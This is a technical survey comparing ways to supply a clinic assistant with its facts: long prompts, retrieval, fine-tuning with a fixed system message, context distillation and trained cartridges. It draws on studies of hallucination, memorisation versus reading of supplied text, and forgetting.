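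Llama 3.1 8B fabricated answers to about 40% of these unanswerable questions when given 32,000 tokens of text. Chan and colleagues used the same model, but their experiment could not have detected this weakness because it included no unanswerable questions. At 128,000 tokens, the model's fabrication rate fell to about 32%, but it also answered fewer questions correctly overall, so the longer text did not make it more useful.

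The exact rates vary widely between studies. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), an earlier study using the same method, found that Qwen3 Next fabricated 40.9% of answers at 32,000 tokens, compared with 7.04% in Roig's later test. GLM 4.6's performance fell sharply at 200,000 tokens in both studies. Neither result shows whether retrieval would have done better, since a model can also invent an answer when a search returns nothing useful.

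### Whole documents against retrieved passages

Few studies compare the two methods on current models. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does so for factory safety training, using 162 questions with expert-checked answers about a milling machine, a computer-controlled lathe and a robot arm. GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano answered each question in three ways: with the manuals for all three machines in the prompt, with passages from a vector search, and with passages from a keyword search. The manuals came to about 248,000 tokens and the retrieved passages to about 8,500.

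Averaged over the two models, 73.1% of answers were correct with the whole manuals, 65.4% with vector search and about 61% with keyword search. Of the 324 pairs of answers comparing the whole manuals with vector search, 52 were correct only with the whole manuals and 27 only with vector search. Hamilton and colleagues found this difference statistically significant, but their test treated the two models' answers to the same question as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty. Responses took an average of 4.7 seconds with the whole manuals and 5.4 with vector search, a difference that could easily be chance.

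The judge, GPT-5 Pro, marked answers as correct or incorrect and did not count hallucinations. Some reference answers relied on information missing from the text of the manuals. When a system rightly replied that the manuals did not give the answer, the judge marked it wrong. The 26.9% of answers marked wrong when the system was given the whole manuals therefore include some replies that a safety trainer would want.

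Supplying the whole manuals cost about 11.8 cents per question, 26 times as much as vector search at 0.45 cents. These costs match the full list price for every token. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much, the largest discount Anthropic advertises, the whole manuals would cost a little under three times as much as vector search. That saving requires questions to arrive often enough for the provider to keep the cache.

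Hamilton and colleagues review earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. In some, long prompts beat retrieval when the model was strong enough, while in another, retrieval did better with fewer tokens by keeping the passages in their original order. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, also found that this simple form of retrieval matched or beat more complicated pipelines on long documents.

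A rough calculation shows why the results can differ. Let a be the model's accuracy when it receives a few correct passages, m the share of questions for which the search misses them, and L the accuracy lost by supplying the whole text instead. If the model is always wrong after a miss, retrieval scores a(1 − m) and the whole text scores a − L, so the whole text is more accurate whenever L is less than a × m. With a at 95%, the break-even loss would be 5.4 points at Anthropic's miss rate of 5.7% and 1.8 points at its rate of 1.9%, although Anthropic counted missed documents, not missed questions. In Akarsu and colleagues' financial test, even the best search missed the right document for 18.4% of questions, so the whole text could lose up to 17.5 points and still be more accurate, if it fitted in the prompt.

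For the clinic, L is probably small with a current model, because the text is short and most questions need only one line of it. The fixed text is therefore likely to be at least as accurate as retrieval on questions its 200 facts cover. This could change with a weaker model, since Du and colleagues found that much of the loss in two small open models had already occurred by 7,000 tokens.

A developer can also combine the two methods. Chan and colleagues suggest preloading a core text and searching only when a question is unusual or very specific. *Enhancing Cache-Augmented Generation (CAG) with Adaptive Contextual Compression for Scalable Knowledge Integration* (Agrawal and Kumar, 2025) proposes a small classifier that compares each question with the preloaded text and starts a search when the text does not seem to cover it. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, loads a file of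 background notes at the start, and the model decides when to search the project's other files.

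## Training with the background text in the system message

The clinic could also fine-tune a model on a few thousand sample conversations, with the same 200 facts in each system message. This might teach the assistant a suitable tone, or when to refer a patient to a nurse. But the sample replies also contain prices and opening hours that are new to the model, and several studies have found that training on unfamiliar facts makes a model less accurate. Including the facts in every system message may prevent this, but the model may still memorise them rather than use the copy in the system message.

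### Why unfamiliar answers can encourage guessing

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, illustrate the problem with an example about a man called John Estes. A model with no information about Estes is trained to answer "1987" when asked when he was born. Training raises the probability of that answer even though nothing in the question or the model's weights points to it. The model can then generalize by giving plausible years for other people it has no information about. If the training data contains no replies that express ignorance, "I don't know" also becomes less likely.

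Later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used Google's PaLM 2-S and simple questions from the database Wikidata, such as where a town is located. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collecting the most likely answer and 16 random ones each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and used its closed-book accuracy on other questions as a stand-in for hallucination.

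The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm when Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, but they did a lot of harm after 50 passes. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the early stop and 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

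This formula fitted the results well across all the runs: accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U. K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model had learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the known ones adds about 3.7 points to accuracy, and learning all the unknown ones subtracts about 4.2.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (November 2025) looked at where the errors occur and what changes inside the model. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on reworded biographies of 2,000 of these people to teach it their details. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the 2,000 and tested it on the other half.

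When Dang and colleagues replaced all the training questions about one attribute with questions about the 1,000 unfamiliar people, accuracy on that attribute fell by 56.4%. It fell by 1.1% on the other three attributes, whose training questions were still about familiar people, and by 9.2% on real-world questions. The drop was smaller when some of the questions on the affected attribute were still about familiar people.

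The model also paid less attention to the person's name when it began its answer. This fits the John Estes explanation, since a model that names any plausible year does not need the name. Attention and accuracy fell together, but this does not prove that one caused the other. Moving a small set of familiar questions to the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy. When these questions made up 20% of the data, accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained only on familiar people.

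Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that the cause is instead interference between new facts and similar ones already in the weights. They taught models invented facts about places, some identified by realistic names and others by random codes. Training on the realistic names made the models forget real facts, and the forgetting grew sharply as the number of new facts rose. Training on the codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. If a learned habit of guessing had caused the forgetting, the codes should have caused just as much.

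In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by about 15 points as it learned new ones. They reduced the drop to about 2 points by penalising the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy, and it still learned nearly all the new facts. However, they counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the same question correctly. A habit of inventing answers about people the model had never known would not show up in that count, so both explanations could be correct.

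Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (August 2026) give better evidence on that habit in *Stick to What You Know*, because they also counted refusals. They split 3,468 sample replies into separate claims and asked Qwen3-4B, before any fine-tuning, five differently worded questions about each one. They classed a claim as known if the model could recall it consistently. They then made three training sets in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known. Each set had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary replies and 302 refusals. The table gives the share of the trained models' claims that outside evidence supported, leaving out refusals.

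| Known claims in training | Supported, varied topics | Supported, biographies | Refusals on 500 biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Although the training sets had equal numbers of refusals, one model refused 214 biographies and another only 4. Interference between stored facts does not easily explain this difference. It seems more likely that the models learned from the unknown claims to answer whether or not they knew the facts. In the middle row, replacing half of the known claims did about as much harm as replacing all of them, which suggests that diluting the unknown claims with known ones may not help much.

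The more cautious model was also less informative. It made 2,679 supported claims in its biographies, compared with 4,268 for the model trained on half-known claims. Becker and colleagues found that their full method sometimes made a model refuse questions about well-known subjects.

### What the text in the prompt changes

Becker and colleagues exclude any claim that the prompt supplies from their definition of unknown facts. A sample conversation about the clinic's prices therefore contains no unknown facts if the price list is in the system message. The model should learn from the conversation to look up the price in the list, which it can't do if the list is missing.

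The training loss also gives a reason to expect the text to help. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss is −log p, and training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the clinic opens at 8:00 on weekdays. Without the text, the model might give "8:00" a probability of 5%, so the increase is proportional to 0.95. With the text, it might give 97%, so the increase is proportional to only 0.03. The weights then change much less, which should reduce both guessing and interference with other facts.

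Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, tested how including documents in training prompts affects a model. They fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen3, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the right subject. Models trained with a larger share of relevant documents did better on new questions when the documents supported the correct answer, but worse when they had no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, likewise found that models trained with supplied text rely more on such text and less on their weights.

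Uzunoglu and colleagues call this "context addiction" and treat it as a weakness, which it is for a model that has to answer exam questions without help. The clinic would mostly welcome it, because its own timetable is the best authority on its hours. The assistant should follow that timetable even if its weights alone would produce a different answer.

They also prove that a longer text never increases the minimum amount of information a model must store in its weights to reach a given error rate. The proof is that a model with the longer text can ignore the extra part and do what it did before. This shows that a model can store less without making more errors, not that training will lead it to do so. Also, the documents in their fine-tuning experiment varied from one question to the next, whereas the clinic's text is always the same.

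### Reading or memorising

For a reply a to a question q with the system text s, the training loss is −log p(a | s, q). If s never changes, any rule that uses both s and q can be replaced by one that uses only q and gives the same answers. For example, if the text includes an opening time, the model can look it up there or store "weekdays, 8:00" in its weights. Both reduce the loss equally, so we can't tell from the loss which one the model does. We also can't tell by testing it on new conversations with the same system message.

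A model can also rely partly on reading the text and partly on memory. Suppose it is choosing between 8:00 and 9:00. Reading the text adds r to the score of whichever time is written there, and memory adds m to the score of 8:00. In training, the text says 8:00, so both add to that score, and the probability of 8:00 is 1/(1 + e^−(r+m)). If r + m is 6, the probability is 99.8%, regardless of how much comes from r and how much from m.

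Suppose the clinic changes its opening time from 8:00 to 9:00 and updates only the system message. Reading now favours 9:00 by r points, but memory still favours 8:00 by m points, so the probability of the correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(m−r)). With r = 5 and m = 1, it is 98%. With r = m = 3, it is 50%. With r = 1 and m = 5, it is 2%, and most patients who ask are told to come an hour too early. Staff who checked the system message would not find the cause, because the message gives the correct time.

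A model without fine-tuning would probably have followed the edit, since it could only have got the time from the text. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model's answers harder to correct by editing the text, and the clinic would not notice the problem until a fact changed.

The model will probably learn mostly to read the background text rather than memorise it. Current chat models can already look up a time in a short text, so the loss starts low and leaves little to learn. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn new facts slowly, so a short training run may end before the model memorises much. In small artificial tasks, Uzunoglu and colleagues found that models came to depend on examples in the prompt for some rules, such as flipping a bit, but not for others, such as a Caesar cipher. They suggest that models rely on the prompt when it offers an easier solution. Copying a time from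 a line of text is easy, so models will probably rely on the prompt here too.

However, repetition could make the model memorise the facts. If the clinic has 5,000 sample conversations about 200 facts, each fact appears about 25 times in one pass through the data and 50 times in two. Dang and colleagues used 50 rewordings of each biography to make sure that a model knew the facts in it, although biographies are a different kind of training text.

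In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that models rely more on supplied text early in fine-tuning, then less as it continues. Scores on standard benchmarks kept rising during the decline, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) attributes this to the many training examples whose answers the model already knows, because training on them strengthens its reliance on memory at the expense of the text. The model doesn't know the clinic's facts at the start, but if the text never changes, it may learn them during training. Every example would then have an answer it already knows, so the risk should grow with each pass through the data.

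Developers often mix in general training data to preserve a model's other abilities, but this could add to the problem. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few examples in three common fine-tuning datasets depend on text supplied by the user, and suggests that models therefore learn to give such text less weight. It is unclear whether the same would happen with text in a system message.

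### Swapping a fact

One way to check for memorising is to delete the system message and ask again. If the model still answers 8:00 and gets most of the other facts right too, it has memorised them. If it fails, that does not show that it was reading the message, because it may have memorised the facts but need the familiar text as a cue to recall them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, found this in Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on short texts that each contained several facts. The models were much worse at recalling facts that came late in a text. When the researchers put the preceding part of the text back in the prompt, without the answer in it, the probability of the correct answer almost recovered.

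The clinic's model might have stored 8:00 in the same way and produce it only when the 200 lines from training come first. The cases differ somewhat, because Zhou and colleagues trained their models to predict the texts themselves, whereas the clinic would train only on the replies. Still, deleting the text removes both the information and the cue, so the result is hard to interpret.

A better test keeps the text and changes one fact. The clinic changes the opening time from 8:00 to 9:00, leaves the other 199 lines alone, and asks the question in several ways. If the model answers 9:00, it used the text, and if it answers 8:00, it relied on memory. The new value should be plausible, because a model might reject an opening time of 3:00 as unlikely. The clinic should repeat this for many facts and run the same test on the model before fine-tuning. If the original model follows 195 of 200 edits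 and the fine-tuned one follows 150, fine-tuning has made the model less likely to use the text.

Uzunoglu and colleagues ran a similar test with misleading documents. After training on relevant documents, their models followed misleading ones more often, so the training had made them rely more on the documents they were given. But each question had its own documents, so the result is weak evidence about a model that has seen the same text thousands of times.

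The remedy is to make the same kind of change during training. The clinic could write several versions of its text with different opening hours and change the sample replies to match. Suppose four opening times appear equally often. A model that ignores the text can at best give each one a probability of 25%, for a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, while one that uses the text can bring its loss close to zero. Even if nine in ten conversations use one time and the rest all use a second, ignoring the text gives a loss of at least 0.33.

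The clinic should change each fact independently. If there were only four complete versions of the text, the model could learn to recognise a version from its first line and recall the answers that go with it. With 200 facts and four values for each, there are far too many combinations for that.

Liu, Chang and colleagues used this idea, but with the facts in the weights. They wrote several sets of facts about invented people and trained a separate add-on to the model, called an adapter, on each set. They then trained one more adapter to answer the same questions differently depending on which set of facts was attached. Since the questions did not change, this last adapter could lower its loss only by using the attached facts. They then removed the fact adapters and kept the last one. In their tests, this improved factual accuracy more than earlier methods did. The clinic's version would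 put the changing facts in the system message.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* includes training examples in which the prompt states false facts that contradict the model's existing knowledge, and the correct reply follows the prompt. It is uncertain how much this kind of training helps, since Goyal and colleagues describe the gains from their own remedies as limited. Another drawback is that a model trained to follow any text will repeat a typing error in the price list.

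Another option is to train only some of the model's weights. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned 1% of the new facts, compared with 95% in ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew was 93%, compared with 78% in ordinary fine-tuning, and it still learned to answer in the required form. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that training only the attention layers made models follow the supplied documents more closely, whether the documents were right or wrong. These results suggest that the clinic could teach its assistant how to answer while storing few of the clinic's facts in the weights, though neither study used a constant background text.

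### Training on passages that change

With retrieval, the passages in the prompt change from question to question, so training on them provides some of this variety without planning. The loss becomes −log p(a | d, q), where d is the passages retrieved for q. The model could still memorise the answer to each question, because the same question always comes with the same passages. But when there are thousands of facts that each appear only once or twice, memorising them is slow, while reading the answer from the passages works for every question.

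RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), from 2024, is an early method of this kind. It trains a model to answer from prompts that mix useful documents with distracting ones. *DeepThink* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline for an assistant on an advertising platform. GPT-4-turbo rated, from 1 to 5, the accuracy, completeness and other qualities of answers to real users' questions. Mistral 7B averaged 4.05 without fine-tuning and 4.21 with RAFT.

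Li, Luo and colleagues' own method, which trained the same model on simulated conversations and retrieved documents, averaged 4.50. A version without the documents averaged 4.38, so most of the gain over RAFT probably came from the conversations. The ratings measure general quality, not hallucination.

In *Finetune-RAG*, Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) looked more directly at false information. Each of their 1,653 examples had a question, a passage with the correct answer, an invented but plausible passage, and a sample reply that used only the correct passage. Every example had the same system message, which contained no facts, only instructions to use the information provided and add nothing else.

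A single pass of training on 80% of the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct answers from 77.0% (127 of 165) to 98.2% (162 of 165) on the 10% reserved for testing. GPT-4o judged the answers. When XML tags marked where each passage began and ended, the final score was slightly lower, at 97.0%.

The test questions were new, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the improvement. It is less certain what the model learned to recognise. Lee, Lin and Tan hoped that it would notice clues such as an outdated document or a company with a similar name. But the test passages came from the same collection as the training passages, so the model may have learned to recognise a style that the invented ones shared. A better test would use mistakes from a real search, such as finding the clinic's vitamin D price for a question about B12. That price is true and comes from a reliable document,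 so a model trained to spot invented passages might still quote it.

Training on swapped facts teaches a model to trust the text it is given, which is mainly what a clinic needs if it writes its own system message. A system that searches the web also needs the model to distrust some of that text, which Finetune-RAG teaches.

### A learned system message without facts

*Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) presents SynTra, a method that adds a series of learned vectors to an ordinary written system message. Unlike a cartridge, which stores a document, these vectors were learned from an exercise that contained no information worth storing. The model received a list of random names and had to return the first few that began with a certain letter. Any name not on the list counted as a hallucination. The lists changed from one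 example to the next, so the model had to read them.

Jones and colleagues trained either the added vectors or all of the model's weights on this exercise. They mixed in ordinary prompts on which the model had to keep its original outputs, so that its other behaviour would stay stable. They then tested two models with 13 billion weights, Orca and Vicuna, on answering questions from search results, summarising meetings and writing clinical reports from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4 checked each output against the source, and an output counted as a hallucination if it contained even one unsupported statement. The table gives the percentage of outputs that counted as hallucinations.

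| Model | What they trained | Search answers | Meeting summaries | Clinical reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Nothing | 12.2 | 18.1 | 47.0 | 25.8 |
| Orca | All weights | 19.6 | 28.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Orca | System message | 10.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 18.3 |
| Vicuna | Nothing | 26.2 | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna | All weights | 21.1 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 33.7 |
| Vicuna | System message | 24.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |

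For Orca, the learned system message reduced hallucination on all three tasks, although most of the average gain came from clinical reports. Training all the weights raised Orca's average hallucination rate. For Vicuna, the two methods were almost equal on average, and the learned system message slightly increased hallucination in meeting summaries. Without the ordinary prompts, Vicuna's average rate rose sharply, to 48.3% with the learned system message and 58.2% with all the weights trained.

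These results are mixed and come from old models, but they show that training a system message can make a model keep more closely to a text it is given. The vectors contained no facts about the meetings or the patients, so the experiment does not show that a system message containing facts would have the same effect.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare training on a constant, factual system message with retrieval under equal conditions. Uzunoglu and colleagues come closest, but they varied the documents and did not include a search step. Lee, Lin and Tan kept the system message constant, but it contained no facts.

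A fair comparison would start with one model, the clinic's 200 facts and one set of sample conversations. One copy of the model would train with all the facts in its system message, and another with only the few lines that a search returned for each question. After training, each copy would keep receiving facts the same way. Both would answer questions about unchanged facts, facts edited after training, and things the clinic never wrote down. The researchers would count false answers and abstentions separately, and record when the search missed the right line.

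A third copy should have the full text in its prompt but no fine-tuning. If it answered as accurately as the copy trained on the text and followed edits better, the clinic could skip the training.

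## Training the knowledge into the model and removing the text

In context distillation, the developer trains the model to memorise the facts and then deletes the text from the prompt. The clinic, by contrast, fine-tunes its model with the 200 facts in the system message so that the model will keep relying on that text. Distillation avoids the cost of a long prompt, and there is no search that could miss the right passage, but every answer then depends on what the model has memorised.

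### From conduct to facts

Askell and colleagues used the method to make a model behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They found that starting each conversation with 14 invented sample dialogues brought the model much closer to this. The samples were 4,600 words long and filled more than half of the models' 8,192-token context window. They then trained a model to behave without the samples as it had behaved with them, which worked better than fine-tuning it on the samples themselves.

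Facts have proved harder to train into a model than tone. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, fine-tuned copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro on chats in ten different tones, such as formal or sarcastic. A second model matched the replies to the right tone 96.3% of the time. When they fine-tuned Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, it answered only 11% of the questions about them correctly. In almost 4,000 further experiments, models learned facts much better from question-and-answer pairs than from articles, and they retained numbers less well than categories, which is a problem for a clinic whose facts are mostly prices and times.

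### How the student learns from the teacher

Distilling facts therefore usually begins with questions. A model with the clinic's text in its prompt writes many of them and answers each one. Two versions of the model then process every question and answer. The *teacher* is the original model with the text in its prompt, and the *student* is a copy without the text. At each token of the answer, both assign a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

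The training loss is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ T(v | c, hᵢ) · ln[T(v | c, hᵢ) / S(v | hᵢ)]

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer, c is the clinic's text, and hᵢ is the question plus the answer up to token i. T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a possible next token v. Only the teacher's probabilities depend on c. The loss is zero when the student's probabilities without the text exactly match the teacher's probabilities with it.

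Suppose a patient asks when the clinic opens on weekdays, and the next token is the time. The teacher gives 97% to 8:00, 2% to 9:00 and 1% to a third option. The student has no timetable and gives them 5%, 60% and 35%. The divergence at this token is 0.97 ln(0.97/0.05) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.60) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.35), or about 2.77. If training moves the student to 90%, 6% and 4%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. The timetable hardly affects the prediction of words such as "The clinic", so the divergence there is close to zero even before training.

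Ordinary fine-tuning would push the student's probability for each word in the sample answer towards 100%, even where "is open from" would do as well as "opens at". *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) describes a version of context distillation that doesn't use questions. The student receives only the later part of a document and learns to match the predictions of a teacher that also receives the earlier part.

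### Distillation against retrieval

Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, compared distillation directly with retrieval. They used four collections of about 200 documents each and tested the models on 1,000 questions per collection, which a larger model had reworded to make sense without the documents. For each collection, the small open model Llama-3-8B wrote about 30,000 training questions, roughly one for every ten tokens of text. The same model then served as both teacher and student. Training changed only an adapter (a set of extra weights) and took 24 hours on one graphics processor.

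In the retrieval test, the model received the seven documents that best matched the question in a vector search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Llama-3-8B | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, closed-book | 22.1 | 61.2 | 38.2 | 20.8 |
| Trained on raw text, closed-book | 39.5 | 63.1 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, closed-book | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 69.8 |
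| Distillation, closed-book | 86.1 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 79.5 |
| Untrained, with retrieval | 86.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 78.6 |
| Distillation, with retrieval | 88.5 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 77.8 |
| Untrained, given the right document | 94.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 84.3 |

Distillation averaged 88.4% without any text in the prompt, and retrieval averaged 89.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions averaged 80.7%, so most of distillation's advantage over it probably comes from learning the teacher's probabilities. The student did worse on three of the four collections when a stronger teacher, Llama-3-70B, provided the answers and probabilities. Kujanpää and colleagues suspect that the student was learning the larger model's style instead of the facts.

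The comparison may favor distillation. With the right document in its prompt, the untrained model averaged 93.9%, so search failures lowered retrieval's score by almost five points. The search had no reranking step, and a better search would probably have recovered some of that loss. The scores also depend on the marking method. Llama-3-8B judged the answers and accepted those with the right meaning. When Kujanpää and colleagues instead required the reference answer to appear word for word, retrieval averaged 73.4% and distillation 69.1%. They point out that a model with the passage in its prompt can copy the wording, which gives it an unfair advantage on this measure. But the clinic wants prices and telephone numbers copied exactly.

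Distillation did much better with more training questions. On the New York Times articles, a version that used a specialised model to write questions scored 83.0% with 5 training questions per test question and 96.8% with 200. With 200 training questions per test question and some general training data mixed in, distillation beat retrieval on three of the four collections. At the original density of one question per ten tokens, the clinic's 5,000-token text would need only about 500 questions.

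Distillation and retrieval together averaged 90.0%, slightly better than either alone. The exception was Reddit, where many posts resemble one another and the search often returned the wrong ones. An adapter trained on prompts that mixed the right document with distracting ones scored highest on Reddit, at 82.4% with retrieval, but that training made the model worse without retrieval.

Retrieval clearly outperformed distillation on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Llama-3-8B scored 53.0% with neither method, 73.7% with distillation and 79.5% with retrieval. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 43.5%, 73.4% and 83.5%. Each training question came from a single paragraph, so the distilled models were not trained to combine facts from several. Adding retrieval to the distilled models gave the best results, 82.1% for Llama and 87.0% for Qwen.

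*Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (Jan, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness after ordinary fine-tuning. Five models were trained on questions about 126 facts from 2024. They answered 45% to 61% of reworded questions correctly, but only 21% to 30% of questions that required them to apply the same facts more broadly. A clinic's model might correctly state that a B12 injection costs £35 and a vitamin D injection £45, yet fail to work out that £75 will not pay for both. Size helps with direct questions, where Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 38% with 1.5 billion weights to 72% with 72 billion.

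### Facts the student cannot guess

In other experiments, the gap between a distilled model and one given the text was much larger. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on each of 20 research papers. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with a reference answer. The model scored 0.148 before training and 0.764 with the paper in its prompt. Standard distillation reached 0.442, and the best of the 11 training methods tested reached 0.558. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because research papers are longer than the documents in Kujanpää and colleagues' collections, and counting shared words is stricter than asking a model to judge.

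Cho and colleagues mainly wanted to know why a popular form of distillation does badly on facts. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes its own answers without the text, and training then compares its probabilities with the teacher's, so the student trains on the sort of answer it will give in use. The method also reverses the KL divergence by swapping S and T in the formula. In Cho and colleagues' test, it scored 0.390, below standard distillation.

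One cause is the reversed divergence, which raises a token's score in proportion to the probability the student already assigns it. Suppose the answer is a new nurse's surname, to which the teacher assigns a probability of 97% and the student 0.01%. The ordinary divergence pushes the surname's score up with a strength of about 0.97, and the reversed one with a strength of about 0.001. The student tends to assign such tiny probabilities to facts that exist only in the clinic's text.

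Training on the student's own writing causes a second problem. If the correct code is ABCD and the student starts with X, training can only teach it what should follow X. It has to learn to start with A before it can practise B, and so on to the end of the code. Cho and colleagues tested this with 64 invented keys, each paired with a random code. With the ordinary divergence and answers written by the teacher, the student learned even long codes almost perfectly. When the student wrote the answers, its accuracy fell sharply on codes longer than a few dozen tokens. Their method uses the teacher's tokens and the ordinary divergence wherever the two models strongly disagree, and lets the student write the rest.

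The clinic's telephone number is short enough to avoid the worst of the second problem, but the first problem would still apply. A developer who wants to store facts should therefore check which divergence a distillation tool uses. Kujanpää and colleagues also tried the reversed divergence, and it did worse on all four collections.

### Training a cache and leaving the weights alone

Eyuboglu and colleagues use the same loss to train a cartridge, a small key-value cache that replaces the text. On LongHealth, a set of questions about long medical records, accuracy was 3.7 points higher with the distillation loss than with next-token prediction on the same training conversations. Cartridges use so little memory that one server can handle many more users at once. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured up to 26.4 times as many tokens per second when users asked about different texts.

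A cartridge takes much longer to make than an ordinary cache. Training one for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, whereas the model can process a long text in seconds. The training is worthwhile only if enough people ask about the same text.

A cartridge can also be made from a text that is longer than the model's context window. Eyuboglu and colleagues made one from a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few written sources, for a model with a 128,000-token window. The model's translations scored 11.0 points higher with the cartridge than with about the first 130,000 tokens of the book. The score is out of 100 and measures how many short runs of characters match a reference translation.

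*Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES* (Diaz, 2025) examines where a cartridge stores its content. During training, the keys barely changed, while the values changed substantially. Diaz then replaced the keys of a cartridge trained on medical records with those from one trained on a financial report. With Llama 3.1 8B, the number of correct answers fell only from 76 to 68 out of 200, which suggests that the values hold most of the content. But only 34 questions were answered correctly both before and after the swap, so it affected individual answers far more than the totals suggest.

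Hardalov and colleagues found that cartridges do not combine as easily as text. They trained a separate cartridge on each of 20 patients' records and asked multiple-choice questions with five options. Qwen3-8B scored 73.6% with only the right cartridge loaded. With all 20 loaded, it scored 26.0%, below the 37.5% it scored with no records. Training the cartridges together raised the score to 79.0% with only the right one loaded and 77.8% with all 20. A cartridge for a new document would therefore probably need some training alongside the existing ones.

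Putting everything in one large cartridge did not work well either. On the patients' records, the best single cartridge scored 72.6%, compared with 80.1% for separate cartridges. On 380 financial reports, it scored 14.1%, compared with 45.0%. Numbers from different reports seem to interfere with one another when they share a cartridge.

Cartridges selected by search scored about as well as ordinary retrieval. On the patients' records, they matched the best score for retrieved text, 75.4%, with 2,673 tokens in the prompt instead of 9,860. They scored slightly higher than retrieved text on long stories and articles (75.3% against 73.9%), and slightly lower on technical support notes (71.0% against 73.2%) and the financial reports. Hardalov and colleagues suggest that retrieved text did better on the support questions because the answers depended on exact wording.

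### Forgetting other things

Storing facts in the weights can weaken a model's existing abilities. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, Llama-3-8B averaged 38.3% across six subjects before training. It scored 34.0% after Kujanpää and colleagues' distillation and 31.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. To limit the damage, Kujanpää and colleagues filled half of each training batch with general requests unrelated to the documents and trained the student to keep its original probabilities on those requests. This raised its exam score to 37.2% and lowered its average accuracy on the four collections by only about half a point.

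Cartridges seem to cause less forgetting because the model's weights stay the same. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, accuracy on MMLU fell from 54.7% to 54.3% as they increased the cartridge's size, and from 54.7% to 45.3% with an adapter of similar size.

*MIXSD* (2026) attributes a model's forgetting to training on answers that the model itself would have been unlikely to write. Its remedy is to have the model write the training answers, one token at a time, with the correct answer in its prompt for some tokens and not for others. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on a small set of facts about invented people, places and organisations. General ability is the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

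| Training | Invented facts recalled | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 46.1% |
| Student writes its own answers | 99% | 61.8% |
| Mixed, 30% of tokens uninformed | 99% | 70.0% |
| Mixed, 50% uninformed | 97% | 72.4% |
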